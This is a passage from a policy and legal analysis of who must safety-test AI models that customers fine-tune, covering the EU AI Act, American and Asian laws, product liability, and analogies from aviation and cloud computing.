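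This rule mainly concerns image, video and audio models, and it has no compute threshold. A media company could therefore break the law by fine-tuning an image model on its own archive for an afternoon, accidentally weakening its refusals, and putting it into service. The recitals also allow authorities to red-team a system for child abuse material to check compliance, which removes one legal obstacle to testing. The EU could use a similar rule for other specific dangers, such as help with poisons, but it would have to define them as precisely as it has defined these images.

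### When the use is high-risk

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products built around models. A system might consist of a model, its instructions, an interface and access to a database. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), gaps in the definitions make it uncertain where a model ends and a system begins, and who has the provider's duties. A customised model that comes with its own filters and tools could easily raise that question.

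For high-risk systems, the duties depend on what the product does. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to public services, and covers safety components of products like medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release, make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and manage its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The duty to test could well require some red-teaming.

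According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the relevant rule, a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

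A customer can become the provider of a high-risk AI system regardless of how much computing power it uses. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that connects to a general-purpose system and builds a tool to rank job applicants. The company writes instructions and doesn't change the model's weights, but it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then do more testing than a firm that retrains an ordinary model on two trillion tokens and uses it to search manuals.

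Other cases are less clear. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some people in the personnel department use to summarise applications or compare candidates. Under a strict reading of the law, a few employees' use could make the company the provider of a high-risk system. This is awkward for customers of Forge and similar products, who often want a custom model that the whole organisation can use. An agent could add to the difficulty by taking on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

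Retraining is also hard to classify. Schnurr considers a retailer that bought a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds staff appraisals and video analysis and starts using the system for promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether routine retraining on the past year's applications counts, even though it could shift the results for some groups of applicants. The answer depends largely on which changes the original provider planned for in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such assessment to compare the changes with.

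In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and its vendor retrains it on data from newer patients. The update improves the estimates and stays within the vendor's plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But another system raises alarms on the ward based on those estimates, and it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. A customer that retrains a model for one department could cause the same problem in another.

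The law does require vendors to help when their systems become high-risk. Since the amendments of July 2026, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failures, and give it technical access for testing where relevant. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

A checkpoint is a model, so another part of Article 25 matters more to customers who train their own models. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, tools or services must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of general-purpose models need such an agreement even if the model is open-source. The Digital Omnibus also made breaches of both duties punishable by fines, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or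 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

This could change vendors' standard terms. A ban on security testing, like the one in Mistral's partner terms, is hard to reconcile with a duty to agree on the access a customer needs for testing, so a customer with a high-risk project has a good argument for removing the ban. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may also publish template contract terms, which would help smaller customers who can't negotiate.

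These rules do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates, which are later than the Act's original timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, policing and public services |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

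Systems already in service before these dates are mostly exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a custom model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the duties apply. During that time, it would have a reason to avoid large changes, including changes that would make the model safer.

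The Commission still has to explain much of this. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes draft guidelines of 19 May on which systems are high-risk, and Schnurr notes that guidelines on substantial modification and on the division of responsibility are still in preparation. The benefits office should plan on being covered. The health ministry is less likely to be covered, because inspecting drugs does not clearly fit any of the listed areas. That could change if its inspectors began using the model to assess evidence for prosecutions.

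### American and Asian rules

California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. A customer that adds 1 per cent to the computing used for a vendor's frontier model is therefore not covered, even though the finished model is above the threshold.

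The health ministry's 24-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 690 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, so customers who build on models of that size can ignore the threshold.

SB 53 could still affect vendors who customise their largest models. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If a vendor substantially retrained such a model for one customer and handed it over, the vendor would probably have to publish a new report. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A single patient's death after a model gave a nurse the wrong dose would not count as a catastrophic risk.

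New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with a similar focus on large developers, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California usually allows 15 days. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also covered models made by distillation from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That was sensible for customised models, because a customer that trains a small model to imitate a large one can acquire some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computing, as HTX and Mistral did when they used Mistral Large 3 to train Phoenix.

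There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that the order never specified whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and asked for a proposed national law that would override many of them. Congress has not passed a general law that says who must test a customised model, so for now American customers must rely on state law, industry rules and their contracts.

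Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, an organisation that offers a generative AI service to the public is responsible for what the service produces, whether it trained the model itself or uses someone else's through an API. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks. The tester draws at least 300 questions from a bank of requests that the model should refuse, and asks at least 300 others that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. These thresholds are close to the targets in the health ministry's imagined contract. But many of the forbidden subjects are political, so a high score may show that a model avoids criticising the government and reveal little about its knowledge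 of poisons. The measures also exempt organisations that develop and use AI without offering it to the public, and many custom models are for internal use.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more like the American laws because its extra safety duties begin once cumulative training reaches 10²⁶ operations. Its separate duties for high-impact uses, such as healthcare and energy, resemble the EU's rules on high-risk systems.

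The table applies these rules to a 24-billion-parameter model that has had 100 billion tokens of extra training and that a public body uses only internally.

| Law | Would someone have to test the customised model for safety? |
|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | No |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Yes, if the use is on the list, but not before December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | No |
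| New York's RAISE Act | No |
| China's generative AI measures | No, unless the public body offers it to the public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not because of its size, though a high-impact use would bring risk-management duties |

### Is computing power a good measure?

The European Commission bases the threshold on compute because customers can estimate compute fairly easily. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, because retraining a large model on the same text takes more computing. The Commission set a high threshold of one third because a customer that passes it has probably added enough data to make new documentation worthwhile. It concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now, but it expects more to do so as customers use more computing, and it may change its approach. In its published answers, it says the threshold lets most developers build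 on existing models without excessive regulation.

These are good reasons not to make every small firm write a technical file, but compute is a poor indicator of whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it is a much worse one for safety. Fine-tuning the 24-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is roughly a million times less than one third of the original training compute, but fine-tuning on datasets of about this size has measurably weakened refusals in smaller models.

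A large modification can also be fairly harmless. A customer might train a model on three trillion more tokens of ordinary text in its own language, repeat the vendor's safety training and end up with a model that refuses harmful requests as reliably as before. That customer would become a provider, but a customer that removed its model's refusals in an afternoon probably would not.

The Commission's one-third threshold is only an indication, so a regulator could decide that a tiny amount of training had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The case for this is strongest when someone has removed the safeguards from a model that already has systemic risk. It would be much harder to make for an ordinary model that gives dangerous advice to a few hundred inspectors, because systemic risk refers to large effects across the EU market.

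Lowering the threshold would not help much by itself. Thousands more customers would have to document their training data, but none would have to run a refusal test unless their model had systemic risk. A more useful rule would require anyone who retrains a model for public or professional use to repeat a basic set of safety tests and compare the results with the original model's. It could exempt hobbyists and researchers. Customers would need access to the vendor's results. The test questions would also have to change regularly, or developers would train their models to pass them.

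*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers putting more of the duty on the original developer. A law could require vendors to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or to refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. Vendors could do both for models they host. Once a customer holds the weights, the vendor has no technical way to stop further training, so such a law might discourage vendors from handing models over at all.

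A milder option in the same paper would require the developer to state how far a customer can modify a model before it is likely to exceed the safety margin the developer allowed for. This would suit handed-over models better because it only requires disclosing information. Vendors would also have to measure this limit, which few of them publish. For refusals, the margin might run out after a few thousand training examples.

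## Liability for harm, and arguments over who should carry the duty

Even where no law requires a safety test, someone may have to pay damages when an untested model injures a person. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 confirm that software is a product and that its maker can be liable without having been careless. The risk of such claims could persuade vendors and customers to do safety work that their contracts don't assign to anyone.

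### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software whether it is on a vendor's servers or a customer's own machines. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage through that defect, but not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

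Only individuals can claim for damage, though an insurer that has compensated someone can take over the claim. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough. Someone who lost a benefit because a customised model gave the wrong deadline would need a different law to recover the money.

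A customised model may have more than one manufacturer, because the term covers a company that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts its own name on it. A European customer that renamed its model, as HTX did with Phoenix, would therefore probably qualify even if the vendor did most of the work. A public agency could qualify too. The rules apply only to commercial activity, but under the recitals this includes products made for publicly funded services.

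If the vendor's model is a defective component of the customer's product, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Whichever company pays can then try to recover a share from the other. Contracts can settle that share, but they cannot limit what the injured person receives, and national law cannot cap it. A liability cap like the one in Mistral's commercial terms would therefore protect Mistral only against claims from its customer.

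Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. A customer that built its model on Apertus, the free Swiss public model, might be the only party an injured person could sue.

The law also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can still rebut these presumptions, so it has good reason to keep records of safety tests.

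Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that by August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the Directive into national law. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and another five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country adopts it, but they can sometimes enforce it against a public body. In a country that misses the deadline, a public agency might therefore face claims that its vendor could avoid.

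Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so if a customer heavily retrains a 2025 model in 2027, the new rules could apply to the result.

### When the vendor stays liable after retraining

A customer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Whether this moves liability from the vendor to the customer depends largely on what "control" means.

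Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control if it modifies the product itself or "authorises or consents to" a modification by someone else. It also keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. The first part of the definition clearly covers a vendor whose embedded engineers retrain the model. Under Mistral's terms, such work is done on the customer's behalf, but a contract cannot limit Mistral's liability towards an injured person.

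A vendor that sells a checkpoint and training software has also consented to retraining in general. The vendor could reply that it never approved the customer's data or the finished version. The recitals offer some support for this, since under them a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. But that passage concerns added components and connected services, and selling a product for retraining goes much further than failing to forbid retraining.

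| The vendor's part in the retraining | Is the change within the vendor's control? |
|---|---|
| Its engineers do the training | Yes, because the vendor makes the change itself |
| It runs the customer's training job and hosts the result | Very probably, because it authorises the change and can update the model |
| It sells a checkpoint and training software, and the customer trains alone | Probably, though it could argue that it never approved this version |
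| It releases open weights under a licence that lets anyone change them | Unclear. The wording could cover this, but a court may hesitate to make a developer liable for strangers' changes |
| It forbids retraining, and the customer does it anyway | Probably not, unless the vendor can still update the model |

A vendor that keeps control can no longer argue that the defect arose after the product left its hands, which is one of its best defences. It could still argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That argument looks weak when the defect is that a model no longer refuses harmful requests, because researchers have been publishing evidence of this problem since 2023. Finland does not allow this defence.

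Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, favour vendors more. They would run the same tests on the original model and the customised one. If only the customised model gives harmful answers, the customer is liable, and if the retraining made an existing problem worse, both may be liable. In one of their examples, a chatbot gives harmful advice after careless reinforcement learning, and the original vendor is not liable. However, they assume that the vendor gave adequate instructions and no longer controls the model. That assumption fails when the vendor's own engineers did the training.

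Whether a customer becomes a new manufacturer depends partly on whether its changes count as a substantial modification. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a substantial modification must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also increase the risk or change the hazard. This gives vendors an incentive not to investigate how retraining affects safety. If a vendor predicts in its risk assessment that retraining will weaken refusals, the customer can argue that the change was foreseen and so did not make the customer a new manufacturer. A vendor that never looked into the problem could pass on liability more easily, although a court might then be more willing to find the original model defective.

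Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's concept of substantial modification instead, so that anyone who becomes a provider by changing a model also becomes its manufacturer. They would judge changes by more than computing power. Training on human feedback would usually count as substantial, as would fine-tuning on risky data, even if it used little computing. This test suits liability better than the Commission's one-third threshold, because a court has to decide whether the change made the model more dangerous.

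### American product liability and negligence

In the United States, liability is mostly governed by state law. A person can claim that a company was negligent or that its product was defective, and in many states a defect claim does not require proof of carelessness. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* describes a Senate bill that would apply product-liability standards to AI tools, but for now claimants must rely on existing law.

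Courts have long had to decide who is liable when a customer removes a product's safeguard. In 1993 Luis Liriano, a teenager working in a New York supermarket, lost his hand in a meat grinder. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but someone at the supermarket had removed it. Under New York law, Hobart was not liable for a design defect that its customer had created. But New York's highest court held in 1998 that a manufacturer can still have a duty to warn about a modification it could foresee. A jury had assigned Hobart 5 per cent of the companies' responsibility and the supermarket 95 per cent.

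The duty to warn is arguably stronger for a customised model, because a customer may never notice that ordinary training has removed the model's refusals, whereas the supermarket's staff could see that the guard was missing. Some states go further. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that failing to design a product against foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect.

No reported American decision appears to deal with safeguards that a customer's retraining removed. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the federal district court in Orlando, Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia alleged that engineers first built the app's underlying model at Google and that Google later supplied the specialised computing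 the app depended on. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims against Google proceed. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and that work made the product defective. Conway noted that merely publishing similar technology would not have made Google a component supplier. She had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, and no jury examined them because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

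A vendor with embedded engineers helps build the product much more directly than a company that supplies computing. A developer that only publishes open weights is in a better position than that vendor, though it has still supplied a model. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concludes from the case that model developers and cloud providers could all end up in court, and advises companies to record their test results.

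Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so it could apply to a vendor whose engineers saw in testing that the model refused far fewer harmful requests and helped release it anyway. Engineers who never ran the test would not have that knowledge. Negligence law reduces the incentive to skip testing, because it also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered.

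Product liability for harmful advice depends on whether words can be a defective product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions". A claimant would therefore have a stronger case if they sued over the missing safeguard instead of the harmful words. European law similarly does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A chatbot is easier to treat as defective because it is software that produces its own answers, but no court has yet applied the new Directive to one.

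Embedded engineers also provide a service, and courts usually judge services by whether the professional took reasonable care. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a March 2026 lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services. If a vendor helped train a model, a court taking this approach would focus on whether a competent engineer would have repeated the safety tests.

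### Government agencies and their contractors

The customer is often a public body, which may be harder to sue. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the US federal government accepts liability for its employees' negligence, but not for defective products when no one was negligent. It also remains immune from suits over decisions that involve policy judgement. An agency could argue that how much to spend on testing was such a decision. The argument would be weaker if staff had ignored a test that the agency's rules required.

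Contractors can sometimes share this protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about the design of a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. Lawyers disagree about how far this defence extends beyond military equipment.

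Clark and Iorio's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) describes an older rule, from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), as protecting work performed under government direction. In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), the Supreme Court held that this protection is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor that loses an early ruling on it may have to go through a whole trial before it can appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* reports that the lower court found the government had not explicitly required the disputed labour policies at the immigration detention centre GEO ran.

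Two months later, the Supreme Court also declined to protect a war-zone contractor from a lawsuit. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), a soldier injured in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan sued the company that had employed the bomber. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026), federal law did not block his claims because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

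These rulings give vendors a practical reason to settle the safety work in writing. If an agency approves a detailed refusal policy and the vendor follows it, the vendor has at least the beginnings of a defence. If the agency asks only for an accurate model and leaves the rest to the vendor's engineers, the vendor will find it much harder to argue that the government directed it to remove a safeguard.

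### An imagined case

A benefits office has an assistant that answers claimants' questions. The vendor's embedded engineers retrain it on 200,000 of the office's letters and call transcripts. Before the retraining, the model referred questions about medicine doses to a pharmacist. Afterwards it answers them itself, because the letters always gave people a direct answer. The office tests the new version only on benefit rules, where its accuracy has improved.

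Anna, who has diabetes, writes that her payment is late and she cannot afford insulin until Friday. The assistant tells her to halve her dose and gives her the wrong deadline for an appeal. She spends six days in hospital, which costs her €9,000 in treatment and lost earnings, and she loses €1,200 in benefits by missing the deadline.

Experts then put 1,000 versions of her question to both models. The original gives a dangerous answer twice and the customised model 140 times. If *f*₀ is the original model's failure rate and *f*₁ the customised model's, retraining accounts for roughly this share of the customised model's failures:

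(*f*₁ − *f*₀) / *f*₁

Here the share is 138 out of 140, or about 99 per cent, so the retraining almost certainly caused the harm. If the original model had failed 80 times, the share would be only 43 per cent, and the dangerous answer would more likely than not have come from a weakness that existed before the retraining.

If Anna lives in an EU country that has adopted the Directive, she can probably claim the €9,000 from the office, which had the model made for a public service, or from the vendor, whose engineers retrained it. The vendor cannot argue that the defect arose later, because the retraining was within its control. Either could argue for lower compensation because she was partly at fault for following the advice, but this seems unlikely to succeed fully, since people who rely on benefits have reason to trust an official service. She cannot claim the €1,200 under the Directive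 because it is a purely financial loss.

If the assistant belonged to an American federal agency, Anna would have to show that the agency was negligent and that its testing decisions were not a matter of policy. The government might also invoke an exception for misrepresentation. Courts have applied that exception mostly to financial losses, so it threatens her claim for the missed deadline more than her claim for the injury. Her claim against the vendor would be stronger, because its engineers worked directly on the retraining and the danger was well known.

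| Question | EU, under the Directive | United States, with a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Must Anna prove carelessness? | No | Yes against the agency. Perhaps not against the vendor, if the court treats the assistant as a product |
| Can she claim for the injury from the agency? | Probably | Perhaps, but policy decisions are protected |
| Can she claim for the injury from the vendor? | Yes, if she proves a defect | Probably, unless the government directed the relevant choices |
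| Can she recover the lost benefit? | Only under another law | Probably not from the agency, and with difficulty from the vendor |

The result could change if the office had retrained the model alone on an isolated network. In Europe, the vendor's liability would depend on whether selling the checkpoint and software amounted to authorising the change. In America, Anna would probably have to show that the checkpoint was defective when the vendor sold it, or that the vendor failed to warn the office that training on harmless data could remove the model's refusals.

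### Who should carry the duty

Several parties can share liability, but someone has to be responsible for running safety tests. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, argue for placing duties first on the original developer, which here is the vendor. They recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and those who modify their models. They want any rules for original developers to include duties to reduce the risks of later modification, and would add duties for modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Original developers usually have more money and expertise, whereas modifiers range from individuals to large corporations and are much harder for a regulator to supervise.

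The argument from knowledge is much older than AI. Lawfare traces strict product liability to the spread of mass production and quotes the American judge Roger Traynor's remark that manufacturing processes are "frequently valuable secrets" that the public cannot examine. A customer who buys a checkpoint without seeing its training data is in a similar position.

Testing once for many customers would also save money. Suppose 100 customers each spend €60,000 on a round of tests, as the imagined health ministry does, and half of that goes to testing for risks they all share. Together they would spend €3 million on those shared risks. If the vendor instead tested ten typical kinds of retraining at €30,000 each, it would spend €300,000. Customers would still have to check that their own project resembled one of the ten.

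Williams, Schuett and Anderljung acknowledge the main objection, that no vendor can predict every modification. Heavy duties might also lead vendors to forbid useful changes. But a vendor can predict that many customers will train on harmless text, and it can measure how that training affects refusals without knowing any customer's plans.

Vendors argue for customer responsibility mainly through their contracts. Mistral, for example, declares a modified model to be the customer's product. Hacker and Holweg make a more principled argument and would generally hold customers liable for harm that appears only after modification. The customer chooses the data, knows who will use the model and decides whether to release it. A vendor might not foresee that people would ask a benefits office about insulin. A customer that could always pass the cost of an accident to its vendor would also have less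 reason to pay for testing.

Making a customer liable does not give it the skill to find safety problems. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out that anyone who modifies a model may be unable to identify the risks they have added if they lack information about the original. A small firm might also go bankrupt and leave injured people without compensation, which is a good reason to let those people claim from the vendor as well.

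Hacker and Holweg therefore propose "federated compliance". The vendor tests the original model on standard benchmarks. The customer repeats those tests on its own version and adds others for its particular use, and the two share their results. Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary repository of original models, so that investigators can later trace a fault to its source. A new law could then presume that a vendor who had not deposited its model was responsible, unless the vendor showed otherwise. Smaller firms could use a simpler procedure but would remain fully liable for harm.

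The weakness of this plan is that an original model can pass every test and still have unusually fragile refusals. Comparing it with the retrained model would show that retraining had removed the refusals, and the customer would get the blame, even if another vendor's model would have kept its refusals after the same training. The vendor should therefore also publish how well each checkpoint's refusals survive ordinary retraining. Whoever runs the customer's training should repeat the tests after each run, and the customer should make the final decision on release. This division seems fairer than putting the whole duty on either side, because it gives each party work it can do.

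### How aviation approves modifications

Aviation regulators have divided similar work for decades, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung use aircraft modifications as one of their case studies. A manufacturer gets a type certificate after showing the regulator that a design is safe. Another company that wants to make a major change to that design, such as cutting a cargo door into a passenger jet, needs a supplemental type certificate. A change is major if it could appreciably affect the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or other aspects of airworthiness.

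The company first agrees with the regulator which safety rules apply to the change. It then has to prove, through analysis, inspections and ground or flight tests, that the changed parts and everything else the change affects comply. It can rely on the original approval for the rest of the aircraft. After approval, it must provide maintenance instructions and report serious failures. In Europe, a company that has arranged with the original manufacturer to rely on its data needs the manufacturer to confirm that it has no technical objection and to help keep the modified aircraft safe.

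Even this system can miss problems where two companies' designs meet. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair flight 111 off the coast of Canada, killing all 229 people on board. A company other than the manufacturer had added an entertainment system to the aircraft under a supplemental certificate. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the approval process had not ensured that the entertainment system was compatible with the aircraft's emergency procedures. A switch that was supposed to cut power to the cabin left the entertainment system on. The board could not establish for certain which wire started the fire.

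For customised models, the useful part of this system is the rule that whoever designs a change must prove it safe, with the original manufacturer's cooperation. The rest is harder to copy. An engineer can work out which parts of an aircraft a cargo door affects, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so no part of an earlier approval would be safe to reuse. An aircraft modifier also starts from a certified design and agreed rules, whereas most general-purpose models have no safety certificate or required refusal rate.

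Speed is another difference, since certifying an aircraft modification can take months or years, while a customer might retrain a model every week. Regulators could approve a retraining procedure in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. That approach works best when the device has a narrow purpose and the manufacturer can describe the changes beforehand, and many custom language models would not meet those conditions.

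### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

Cloud companies divide responsibility for security with their customers by layer. Amazon is responsible for what it calls security "of" the cloud, which includes its buildings, its hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems apart. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as deciding who has access to their data. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server has to update its operating system, but one that uses managed storage leaves that to Amazon. Independent auditors examine Amazon's side, and customers can read the auditors' reports.

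In 2019 a hacker used a misconfigured firewall to reach data that Capital One, an American bank, kept on Amazon's cloud, including records on about 100 million people in the United States. A bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon shared the blame because it knew about this type of attack and had not built in a protection that its rivals offered. Amazon rejected the criticism but within weeks released a stronger protection that customers could turn on.

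A vendor that knows its models' refusals are fragile could likewise blame the customer whenever customisation removes them, even if a safer checkpoint or a compulsory test would prevent most of these losses. Any division of responsibility should therefore require vendors to fix weaknesses that many customers run into.

The cloud model of responsibility also depends on the layers staying separate. When Capital One misconfigured its firewall, it did not alter Amazon's hardware. A customer that retrains an AI model changes the same weights that contain the vendor's safety training, so the two layers are no longer separate. The comparison works better for the filters around a hosted model, because retraining doesn't change them and the vendor can keep running them. If the vendor hands the model over, it operates nothing after delivery, and an auditor could examine only the original checkpoint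 and the vendor's training and testing records.
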